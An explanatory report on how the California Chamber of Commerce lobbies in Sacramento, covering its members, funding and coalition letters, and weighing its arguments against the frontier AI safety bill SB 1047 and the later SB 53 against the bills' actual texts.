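# The California Chamber of Commerce and its opposition to SB 1047 and other state AI bills

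## What the Chamber is and how it opposes a bill

The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, is a statewide business association based in Sacramento. It lobbies the Legislature, the governor and state agencies on issues from water rights to workers' compensation. In 2024 it led a coalition of business and technology groups against SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The Chamber has since opposed or tried to narrow many other state AI bills, many of them about how ordinary employers, hospitals and utilities use software rather than how AI companies build it.

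Two terms recur in these bills. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually identify such models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53, both begin to apply at 10^26 operations. Legislators acknowledged that this proxy is rough in a finding in SB 53, which says that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk too (the text is in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)). An automated decision system, or ADS, is software that makes or materially assists decisions about people, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Very few companies train frontier models, while almost any Chamber member might use an ADS.

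### Members, staff and money

The Chamber has about 13,000 member companies, which employ a quarter of California's private-sector workforce, according to CalChamber's *2024 Guide to the California Chamber of Commerce* (2024). CalChamber's *Membership Profile* (2025) reports that 68% of members have 100 employees or fewer and 4% have 1,000 or more.

Small firms do not hold most of the seats where the Chamber makes policy, though. Committees of member companies draft positions, and a board of 100 directors votes on them. Only companies at the "Advocate" level of membership can join a committee, and a director must be an owner or senior officer of what CalChamber calls "a significant company". The board meets four times a year and the staff track about 3,000 legislative proposals, so on most bills the staff must be applying general policy rather than waiting for a vote.

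Jennifer Barrera, a lawyer who joined the Chamber in 2010, has been its president and chief executive since October 2021. Ronak Daylami, the policy advocate for privacy and cybersecurity, signed the letters against SB 1047. The stated goal of Daylami's committee is to protect consumers "without stifling innovation" and to spare businesses unnecessary legal liability. Liability became central to the Chamber's case against SB 1047.

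The directors listed in CalChamber's *Board of Directors Bios* as of mid-2026 include executives of Pacific Gas and Electric, Chevron, JPMorgan Chase, Kaiser, AT&T and Disney, along with hotel owners and the heads of two local chambers. None works for Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI or Anthropic. Several of those companies do support the Chamber financially or belong to it:

- Meta lists it among the associations and membership organisations it worked with in 2025.
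- It also appears in Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025), which covers the groups that receive the largest contributions from Google's US policy team.
- Amazon, in its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025), disclosed a payment of $10,000 or more to the Chamber and a separate $20,000 to its political action committee.
- Microsoft's case is less clear. The Chamber is in the $25,000 to $99,000 band of Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY21* and absent from Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24*. The later list shows only groups at $25,000 or more, so Microsoft may have left or may simply have paid less.

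Google's list also has separate entries for two organisations that readers often confuse with CalChamber. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is the national business lobby in Washington. Chamber of Progress is a technology trade group whose chief executive formerly worked at Google, according to LittleSis, a database of ties between powerful people and organisations.

CalChamber is a nonprofit that collects membership dues and sponsorships and sells employers workplace posters, training and other help in complying with labor law. It also markets its lobbying to members as an investment. For 2023, it put the "return" at $104.7 billion, or $6,792 per California employee, by adding up the estimated costs of measures it had helped stop or change. One bill on warehouses accounts for $50 billion of that. This total assumes that every stopped bill would otherwise have become law, so it is not a reliable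 measure of what members gained.

The Chamber spent $5,376,949 on lobbying in 2024, the sixth-highest total in the state. Jeremia Kimelman reports in *Lobbyists Spent More Than $500M in Sacramento Last Year* that Google spent $11.9 million, more than twice as much, and that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, spent $7.4 million. The Chamber accounted for about 1% of the record $545 million that all interests spent that year, a total reported in Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025). The Chamber also lobbied on taxes, water, housing and other issues, and California's disclosure forms do not break spending down by bill, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $5.4 million went to lobbying on SB 1047.

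The Chamber handles election money separately, through three committees. ChamberPAC gives directly to legislators and candidates. JobsPAC, which the Chamber co-chairs with a manufacturers' association, campaigns for candidates independently. CalBusPAC pays for ballot-measure campaigns.

### From committee letter to veto request

A California bill must pass both the Senate and the Assembly, through much the same steps in each. It starts in a policy committee, such as Judiciary, which considers it on the merits. Before the hearing, the Chamber sends the committee a letter with its position and reasons, and committee staff list the organisations for and against the bill in the analysis that members read. At the hearing, a Chamber advocate may testify for a few minutes as a lead witness, while allied groups give only their name and position. Much of the bargaining happens outside the hearing,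 and the Chamber describes its advocates as "deeply involved in behind-the-scenes meetings and discussions" over the wording of bills. Opposition at this stage often fails. For example, the Chamber reported that an AI regulation bill it opposed had cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The appropriations committee places bills that would cost the state a significant sum on a holding list called the suspense file. Twice a year it goes through the whole list in one sitting, passing some bills, often with amendments, and holding others, which usually kills them for the year. The committee takes no testimony that day, so opponents have to make their case beforehand, in letters, in private meetings and in public. SB 1047 reached the Assembly's suspense file in August 2024. That week *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill*, an article in the Chamber's newsletter, CalChamber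 Alert, publicised criticism of the bill by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and by Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose. Because the Chamber is a business lobby with a stake in the bill, these outside critics lent its case some independence.

The bill then goes to a floor vote, where most bills need 41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate. Just before the vote, the Chamber sends every member a floor alert, a short notice restating its position. Local chambers of commerce, about 220 of them in 2024, add pressure from legislators' home districts. After the session, the Chamber publishes a record of how each legislator voted on bills where it took a position. It also ranks legislators by their support for business. In late August 2025, it appealed to the public too, announcing digital advertisements and videos for the last weeks of the session under the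 slogan "Keep California Leading the AI Race" (CalChamber, 2025).

A bill that passes one house goes through the same steps in the other, so opponents get a second chance at each one. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote on the changes.

After the Legislature passes a bill, the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature, and the Chamber sends him a letter requesting a veto. The Legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house but has not done so for more than forty years. In *CalChamber and Strategic Partners Secure Big Wins for Business*, a review of the 2024 session, Barrera (2024) counted 21 bills that the Chamber opposed and Governor Newsom vetoed, including SB 1047, and 30 that it opposed and he signed. Among the opposed bills that reached his desk, the Chamber lost more often than it won, which is a good reason for it to put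 its effort into the earlier stages.

### Positions and coalition letters

The Chamber can change its formal position on a bill as the text changes. Besides "support" and "oppose", its positions include "neutral" and "oppose unless amended". "Neutral" means that the Chamber is not pressing for or against the bill, often because amendments have dealt with its objection. "Oppose unless amended" means that the Chamber names the changes it wants and promises to drop its opposition if the bill's author accepts them. That promise can be very useful to an author who is short of votes, but the author may never accept the offer. The Chamber was still opposed unless amended to SB 966, a bill on pharmacy networks, when Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Barrera listed SB 1047 simply as "Opposed".

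On a contested bill, the Chamber usually writes on behalf of a coalition. A staff advocate drafts the letter, other associations agree to add their names, and the advocate signs for the Chamber. It does the same with state agencies. In August 2026, it commented on a labor regulation on behalf of itself "and the undersigned organizations" (CalChamber, 2026). The Chamber can collect names quickly because it has standing networks. Daylami is the staff contact for its Privacy Coalition, a group of businesses that reviews bills on personal data. Chamber advocates also brief local chamber executives on a weekly call during the session, and CalChamber says these calls have led to letters, emails and visits to legislators.

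A signature on such a letter shows the association's position, not necessarily that of any particular member, and the large technology companies are careful to say so. Meta states that membership is no endorsement of any organisation or policy, and Google's *Transparency* page carries the same disclaimer. Amazon says it may not agree with every position of the groups it pays, but expects its support to advance policy objectives aligned with its interests. Microsoft is the most explicit about its limits, saying it will not support groups that devote an abundance of their resources to working against its direct business interests. A company that keeps paying dues probably finds the Chamber's work useful on balance, but this reveals little about its view of one bill. Membership also lets a company benefit from opposition that it never has to voice.

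Counting signatures can also overstate how many independent opponents a bill has. Google and Meta both list CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, another technology trade group, among the organisations they support or belong to. If all three sign a letter, it has three signatures from groups that share some of the same funders. Positions that companies file under their own names are better evidence. CalMatters, the Sacramento news organisation, collects these from testimony and committee letters in its Digital Democracy database, where Microsoft has its own entry.

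### From "job killer" to Cost Driver

Besides taking formal positions, the Chamber publicly labels some bills. From 1997 the label was "job killer", and the annual list became a fixture of Sacramento politics. In April 2025 the Chamber replaced it with an Affordability Agenda with two lists: Cost Drivers, which it wants defeated or amended, and Cost Cutters, which it wants passed. CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber Announces 2025 Affordability Agenda* (2025) quotes Barrera as saying that the 2024 election had shown how much Californians cared about the cost of living, and that the Chamber could no longer limit itself to bills affecting jobs.

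The new test is easier to meet. To call a bill a job killer, the Chamber had to argue that it would put people out of work. But nearly any new duty on a business costs money, and the Chamber can argue that customers will end up paying. The first list had 22 Cost Drivers. Judging by their descriptions, seven concerned algorithms, data or workplace surveillance, including SB 7 and AB 1018 on automated decision systems. The Chamber labels bills rather than legislators, so Wiener could have two bills among the Cost Drivers and a housing bill among the Cost Cutters.

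The Chamber adds bills to its list in batches during the session. In April 2026, it added eleven Cost Drivers, five of them AI bills, bringing the list to 26, according to CalChamber Alert's *Affordability Agenda*. It can remove a label when a bill changes. The 2025 list included SB 573, which would have more than doubled the corporate tax rate for some employers. After amendments changed the bill's subject, the Chamber removed the label and moved from opposed to neutral on April 3, 2025.

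The Chamber says that more than 93% of the bills it has called job killers over the years failed to get through the legislative process. That figure includes bills that failed for any reason, and many bills fail without the Chamber's involvement. The label also doesn't measure how much effort the Chamber puts into opposing a bill. Barrera counted 18 job killers in 2024, and one reached the governor, who signed it. SB 1047 was not among the 18, even though the Chamber was leading the coalition against it.

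### AI measures the Chamber promotes

The Chamber also sponsors AI legislation. In Sacramento, a sponsor is the outside group that brings a proposal to a legislator, helps draft it and lobbies for it. In 2024 the Chamber sponsored AB 2876, a bill by Assemblymember Marc Berman on teaching about AI in schools, which Newsom signed. According to CalChamber Alert's *Effective CalChamber Advocacy Moves Support Bills to Governor's Desk*, the law only requires the state's Instructional Quality Commission to consider including AI literacy, along with media literacy, when the State Board of Education next adopts English language arts materials. The Chamber also supported another Berman bill, AB 1831, which made it a crime to use AI to create child pornography. Neither bill imposes new compliance duties on most employers the Chamber represents.

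Its other channel is the California Foundation for Commerce and Education, an affiliated think tank that does not lobby on bills. In May 2025 the foundation held a briefing on open-source AI, where the speakers included Cindy Gonzales of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research centre (CalChamber Alert, *Foundation Hosts Briefing on Real-World Uses of Open Source AI*, 2025). The following January, Gonzales and two laboratory colleagues published a primer for state lawmakers, *AI in Eight Pages* (Giera, Gonzales and Donnison, 2026). It acknowledges funding from the laboratory's charitable foundation and the "commitment" of the Chamber's foundation. The primer advocates no specific legislation, according to CalChamber Alert's *CFCE, Lawrence Livermore Partners Release AI Primer for Lawmakers* (2026), and scientists rather than lobbyists wrote it. The think tank is still close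 to the Chamber. The press contact in the foundation's own *CFCE, Lawrence Livermore Partners Release AI Primer for Lawmakers* (2026) has a Chamber email address, and Google lists the foundation next to the Chamber among the groups it funds.

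## The Chamber's objections to SB 1047

SB 1047 changed a great deal between February 2024, when Wiener introduced it, and the end of August, when it passed. Some of the Chamber's objections were fair criticisms of an early version but wrong about the final one.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Before training, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol for testing the model and managing its risks. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such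 harm. The bill also required a yearly outside audit of compliance and gave the developer 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. The attorney general would have enforced the law, which included protections for whistleblowers.

A critical harm was one of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
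- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The Chamber's coalition set out its case in four documents. Eight associations signed a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 26, and ten signed one to the Senate Appropriations Committee on May 8. The coalition issued a floor alert in August, and on September 6, fourteen associations asked Newsom to veto the bill. The May letter repeats much of the March letter word for word, and the veto request does the same with the floor alert.

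### Liability for what other people do with a model

CalChamber's *Floor Alert* compares SB 1047 to a law requiring the designers of powerful engines to guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around one. If somebody did, the designers would be "automatically liable", even if the engine had no defect and they had no part in building the car. The Chamber argued that SB 1047 would similarly hold AI developers responsible for "any potential harm" from models that others built on theirs.

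The final text would have required a developer to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law. A developer that did so would not have broken the law even if a catastrophe followed, so neither "guarantee" nor "automatically" describes the text accurately. A court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols.

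"Guarantee" described the March version of the bill more accurately than later ones. The March version required a developer seeking to certify a model to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, including one that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). A later version required "reasonable assurance", which expressly did not mean full or practical certainty, as Lovely pointed out in *Lies and deception* in response to a similar claim by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The August amendments replaced that standard with reasonable care.

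Wiener's main reply was that developers already faced this kind of liability. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he told the two investment firms that anyone harmed by a model can already sue its developer, large or small, whereas under SB 1047 only the attorney general could sue, and only over the largest models. He overstated his case by adding that a suit required a catastrophe, because under the final text the attorney general could also seek penalties for an imminent threat to public safety, and a court order before any harm occurred. Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models and was one of the few companies the bill would have covered, told Newsom in August that this power to seek court orders was "still a vector for overreach".

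The coalition also gave the example of a company that releases the weights of a covered model, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. A stranger then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that the company had left out. In the veto request, CalChamber (2024) objected that the company would have to guarantee what the stranger might do "years, if not decades" later.

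Under the final text, a court hearing a claim for the resulting harm would have had several questions to settle:

1. Whose model is it? If the stranger used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model and the stranger was its developer. The sponsors' understanding was that responsibility otherwise stayed with the company.
2. Was there a critical harm? In this example, a weapon would have to have caused mass casualties.
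3. Did the company's model materially enable the harm? Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Nor did the sponsors mean to cover an attacker who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, according to Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor.
4. Did the company take reasonable care? Its protocol had to explain how its tests allowed for later modifications, including fine-tuning. If it had tested properly and a reasonable developer would still have released the model, it had not broken the law.

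Read literally, SB 1047's rule on modified models counts a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out nearly every cheap modification. This is probably a drafting mistake, and the company would have owed a duty of care over the original model anyway.

So the company was not automatically liable. But reasonable care would have been very hard to judge for an open model, and the Chamber had a point here. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) viewed the bill favourably, but its staff doubted that a developer could vouch for a model after so much fine-tuning. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13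 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI says that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of the training data. The committee had the bill amended so that a state body could adjust the threshold from 2027. The $10 million minimum, added in August, protected people who fine-tune on a small budget, but any responsibility it lifted from them stayed with the original developer.

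A company can watch for misuse of a model it runs on its own servers and can withdraw the model, but it loses both abilities once it releases the weights, so its lawyers might well advise against releasing them. Critics with no tie to the Chamber had the same worry. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on an earlier version of the bill, warned that an unclear line between a modified model and a new one could put too much responsibility on the original developer. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models.

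Anthropic read the provision in much the same way and liked it. It told Newsom that developers should share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, because this would give them a reason to make their safety protocols work. The disagreement is about whether dangerous models should be open. If a stranger could cheaply modify a model to give advice on weapons, the bill was meant to discourage its release. The Chamber argued in its spring letters that liability should fall on the user who intended the harm. But a terrorist is unlikely to be able to pay the damages for a mass-casualty attack, and may not be deterred by a lawsuit.

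In the spring, CalChamber also warned, correctly, that the penalties "could amount to many millions". The final text capped them at 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for any later one. The maximum for a first violation was therefore $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold and $100 million for a model with $1 billion of training compute. These penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, or damage to or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek uncapped damages, including punitive damages. After a disaster costing $500 million or more, the damages would probably have worried a developer far more than a $10 million penalty.

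### Certifying a model before it exists

The bill's first version required developers to decide, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination", a certification that the model would have no hazardous capability. The coalition called this a catch-22 because developers would have to certify a model before training it but could not test it until it was trained.

The objection was partly right, because hardly anyone at the time could honestly sign the certificate, which exempted a developer from the bill's safeguards and had to be signed under penalty of perjury. But the coalition was wrong to say that the bill stopped developers from training frontier models. A developer that could not sign could still train a model under safeguards, such as cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut it down, and test it afterwards.

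Wiener's April 30 amendments replaced the certificate with an optional "limited duty exemption". In its May letter, the coalition objected that the definition was nearly the same and that developers still had to decide before training. In June, the Assembly privacy committee, where Daylami had once been chief consultant, agreed that the exemption put developers in "an impossible position". Its analysis quotes the Chamber's catch-22 argument at length.

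The committee then removed the exemption, which was almost certainly not what the Chamber wanted. The amendments required every developer of a covered model to meet the full set of duties and made outside audits mandatory.

The Chamber was slow to tell its readers about changes to the bill. On August 9, CalChamber Alert still said the bill required a "positive safety determination before initiating training". The coalition had explained in its own May letter that this requirement had been removed, and by August its replacement had been removed too. The article also placed the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology, although the June amendments had moved it to another agency.

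### Which models, and which harms

The Chamber objected throughout to using computing power as a measure of risk. It argued that the threshold could cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. Wiener replied that 10^26 operations was a clear line that excluded every model then available to the public, and that testing had found no ability to cause critical harm in those models. The privacy committee's staff accepted that the line might be too high or too low, which is why the final text let the state revise it every year from 2027.

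However, only the Legislature could change the $100 million minimum. As computing gets cheaper, a dangerous model might cost less than that and fall outside the law, so this objection holds against the final text.

By August the Chamber was complaining that the bill looked at computing power and cost "rather than capability". This is hard to reconcile with what the coalition had argued earlier. The March version also covered models that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, and the coalition attacked this clause as unclear, a complaint it could have made about any capability test. Wiener removed the clause in June and added the $100 million minimum, a change that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought severely weakened the bill.

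Of the provisions the Chamber objected to, the "kill switch" alarmed open-source developers most. In the spring, the Chamber argued that developers would have to build a shutdown mechanism into their models, which is impossible for a model that other people run on their own machines. The June amendments exempted modified copies outside the developer's control from this requirement, and the final text applied it only to models the developer controlled. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener explained this to Lofgren, who had written that developers would be able to switch off AI systems at any time. Li made a similar claim in her August commentary, and the Chamber was still objecting to "kill switches" in its veto request.

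The bill kept a separate shutdown duty for companies that rent out very large computing clusters, capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and internet addresses, ask what the work was for, and be able to cut the customer off. Few customers would ever have faced these checks, because a cluster that size would need about twelve days at its theoretical top speed to reach 10^26 operations.

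The Chamber called the bill's checks on cloud customers "industry-killing" and predicted that customers would leave American cloud providers. It also quoted a requirement to predict whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model, months after the committee had changed "deploy" to "train". Supporters made the same mistake in their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. Anthropic also listed the checks among the problems that the amendments had left unsolved, though it expected the burden to be manageable.

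The claim that "critical harm" included automated phishing, meaning mass-produced fraudulent messages, is true only in extreme cases. A phishing campaign would have counted if a model ran it with little human oversight and it caused at least $500 million of damage, but ordinary phishing would not have. The Chamber could have put more emphasis on the clause covering "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which is vague.

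In its veto request, the Chamber dismissed the amendments as having touched "certain issues at the edges of the bill", which understates them. Besides the changes already described, the August amendments removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, both of which the Chamber had objected to since March. They also ended civil penalties against developers for safety violations that caused neither harm nor imminent risk. The bill still held developers responsible for most modified copies, and it kept the compute threshold and the customer checks. Anthropic considered the amended bill about halfway between the original and the one it had asked for, and thought the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

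### Would developers leave?

The Chamber's economic argument was that SB 1047 would drive investment out of California and hurt startups as well as large companies. Its main statistic was that the state was home to 35 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, 21 of them in San Francisco, but the veto request gives no source for this. Another signatory, the National Venture Capital Association, sent its own letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August 2024, citing more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised money since 2020 (NVCA, 2024). These figures show how much California had to lose, but they aren't evidence that the bill would have caused any company to leave.

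The Chamber also said the bill put "tens of millions of dollars" in future state tax revenue at risk, but gave no calculation. The coalition's May letter gave the same figure alongside the cost of setting up the Frontier Model Division, which was no longer in the bill by September.

Lofgren gave a more concrete example. Meta had recently decided not to release an advanced model in Europe because of the rules there. But Meta was withholding a product, not moving its offices. Moving would not have exempted a developer from SB 1047 unless it also gave up the Californian market, because, as Wiener pointed out, the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based.

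The bill's supporters also had little evidence that companies would stay. Wiener recalled that people had made similar predictions about California's privacy law and that the technology industry had stayed. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the co-sponsor Encode Justice to Lofgren and other members of Congress, Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of Silicon Valley, who expected reasonable regulation to strengthen the region. Her opinion was informed, but neither side estimated how many companies would leave.

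The Chamber argued that SB 1047 would hurt startups indirectly. Hardly any startup spends $100 million on training a model, and Anthropic agreed that the bill largely exempted smaller companies. But many startups build products on models that larger companies release for free. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents feared that companies like Meta would close their models to limit their liability, leaving startups with nothing to build on. Li made much the same argument about universities. The argument is plausible, but it depends entirely on how developers of open models would have responded to the liability rules, and the Chamber offered only its own prediction of that.

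The Chamber also told Newsom that the bill addressed threats that "in no way appear to be imminent", but gave no evidence. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had told him that, based on its work with biodefense and cybersecurity experts, it saw a potential for serious misuse in perhaps as little as one to three years.

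## The veto, the federal alternative and SB 53

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His main reason was that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger, which the Chamber had argued since March. Smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. The Chamber had likewise called the bill both too broad and too narrow.

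The Chamber and Newsom disagreed about the state's role. The Chamber had told Newsom that the threats did not appear imminent and had argued that AI safety called for federal solutions. Newsom wrote that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve", and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence. The Chamber reprinted these passages, along with those that supported its case, in its January 2025 policy paper, *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI*.

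The overlap on model size is weak evidence that the Chamber changed Newsom's mind, because he could have found that argument in many places, including the Assembly's staff analysis. His veto message does not mention the Chamber's central argument, about liability for what other people do with a model, nor does it mention open models, shutdown switches or checks on cloud customers. A governor chooses which reasons to publish, so the Chamber's campaign may still have mattered, for example by showing Newsom how much of the business world would welcome a veto.

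On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced a working group to study frontier models and recommend rules for them. Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

### Federal rules and the Chamber's own proposal

In its January 2025 paper, the Chamber called AI safety one of the "global issues warranting federal solutions". It argued that state laws would fragment the rules companies had to follow, and that the federal government was already acting. As evidence of federal action, it cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the voluntary safety commitments AI companies had made to the White House, and new standards from the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Newsom had also cited the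 institute's work.

The claim about federal action was soon out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. That June, his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The voluntary commitments never had legal force. In September 2026, Newsom was still calling on the federal government to pass national rules.

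The worry about fragmentation has proved better founded, because other states have also acted. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by letting the state designate a federal law or guidance document, at least as strict as its own incident-reporting rules, for developers to follow instead.

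In its paper, the Chamber asks for national consistency but does not ask Congress to override state AI laws. Assembly staff published long extracts from the Chamber's 2025 letters on SB 53. In those extracts, the Chamber relied on the report of Newsom's working group and did not argue that California should leave the subject to the federal government.

In its own brief proposal, the Chamber said it would support "reasonable safety frameworks" that required certain best practices, prohibited certain applications or punished bad actors, as long as they did not regulate AI systems or models themselves. It was also open to voluntary commitments set out in an executive order or a bill.

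This distinction between a technology and its use is hard to apply to catastrophic risks. Most of the relevant best practices are steps a developer takes with a model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or protecting its weights from theft, so a law requiring them would regulate development. The distinction is clearer when a bank uses software to decide on loans, but the Chamber also opposed AB 1018, which would have regulated automated decisions of that kind.

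### What SB 53 requires

The working group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, a system for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and independent evaluation of models. Wiener then expanded SB 53 to put some of these recommendations into law. The Senate had passed the bill 37–0 in May, before it contained the rules on safety frameworks, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025).

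SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

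Developers with less revenue need only publish a basic report on each frontier model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for not following them. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

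Most of what the Chamber had objected to in 2024 is therefore gone:

| Objection to SB 1047 | What SB 53 does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for what others do with a model | Sets no duty of care and creates no new claim for damages when a model causes harm | Mostly removed |
| Shutdown requirement | Does not require developers to be able to shut a model down | Removed |
| Checks on cloud customers | Contains none | Removed |
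| Compute threshold | Keeps 10^26 operations, but replaces the $100 million training-cost test with a revenue test for the heaviest duties | Kept |
| Large penalties | Caps them at $1 million per violation | Softened |
| Vague definition of harm | Lists specific kinds of incident, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage, and has no clause for "other grave harms" | Softened |

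The Chamber still had complaints about several of these points. It made these complaints in two joint letters with other technology associations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letters at length in its July and September 11 analyses, both titled *SB 53* (2025).

The coalition acknowledged that the bill improved on SB 1047's approach to liability, but it wanted a provision ending a developer's duties once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified its model. The final text does not include one. Companies that release open models must report critical incidents "pertaining to" their frontier models, and it is unclear whether this covers copies modified by unaffiliated companies. They still face much less liability than under SB 1047, which could have made them pay damages for the disaster itself. The reporting duty begins only when the company discovers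 the incident, and the maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million.

In 2024 the Chamber warned that SB 1047 would hurt startups, but by September 2025 its coalition was complaining that SB 53's threshold let small developers off. The coalition pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that it said had built models as capable as those of large developers. The working group's report supports this complaint, cautioning against thresholds based on developer size and giving DeepSeek as an example. However, the coalition was wrong to say that the bill covered frontier models "only if" their developers had $500 million in revenue, because smaller frontier developers also have duties under the bill, though lighter ones.

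The coalition had also cited DeepSeek in July, when it was arguing against a version of the bill with no revenue test, so it objected to the compute threshold as well. It wanted a test based on risk but did not draft one. Its closest suggestion was that the bill anticipate future national or international benchmarks of model capabilities.

In the September amendments, Wiener cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million in an earlier version to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. The coalition still thought this excessive for "a possible paperwork error", although the bill ties the amount to the severity of the violation. The coalition had a better case on the right to cure, which gives a company time to fix a violation before the state penalises it. The July amendments gave companies 30 days to fix the least serious violations. The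 coalition asked for at least 60 days, but the final version has no cure period.

### The amendments and the vote

In January the Chamber had said that no amount of amending could have fixed SB 1047, because the bill was "broken at its core". On SB 53 it was opposed unless amended, and it got much of what it asked for in July:

- **Less detail.** The July version required developers to describe their safety protocols "in specific detail". The coalition compared this to a bank putting the location of its security cameras online. The final version asks for a description of the developer's approach.
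- **Existing documents.** Developers can meet the reporting requirement with model cards, the technical summaries that many already publish with a new model.
- **Narrower definitions.** Wiener merged two overlapping terms, limited catastrophic risk to harm from a single incident and excluded information that is publicly available elsewhere.
- **No rule-making by the attorney general.** The July version let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered. Under the final version, the Department of Technology only recommends changes to the Legislature.

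Wiener narrowed the whistleblower protections more than the coalition had asked. The coalition had objected to classifying contractors as employees, but it suggested a separate term that would protect both groups. The final bill left contractors out, so it does not protect outside testers who report a danger. Wiener also removed a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030, which the privacy committee had added in July.

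The coalition did not get broader rights to redact documents or a more flexible deadline for reporting incidents, although a developer can amend its report as it learns more.

It is hard to say how many of these changes the Chamber caused. The committee's staff wrote that the amendments responded to "opposition concerns", and the Chamber was one of several opponents. At the September hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the last round came from negotiations with stakeholders and Newsom's administration. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill and could veto this one, so his staff probably had more leverage than any trade association.

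That hearing took place on September 11, 2025, and the transcript is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Daylami's testimony for the Chamber took less than a minute. She thanked Wiener for his work since the Chamber last testified, said the Chamber still opposed the bill unless it was amended, and referred members to its letter. Representatives of TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had signed the letter, agreed with her.

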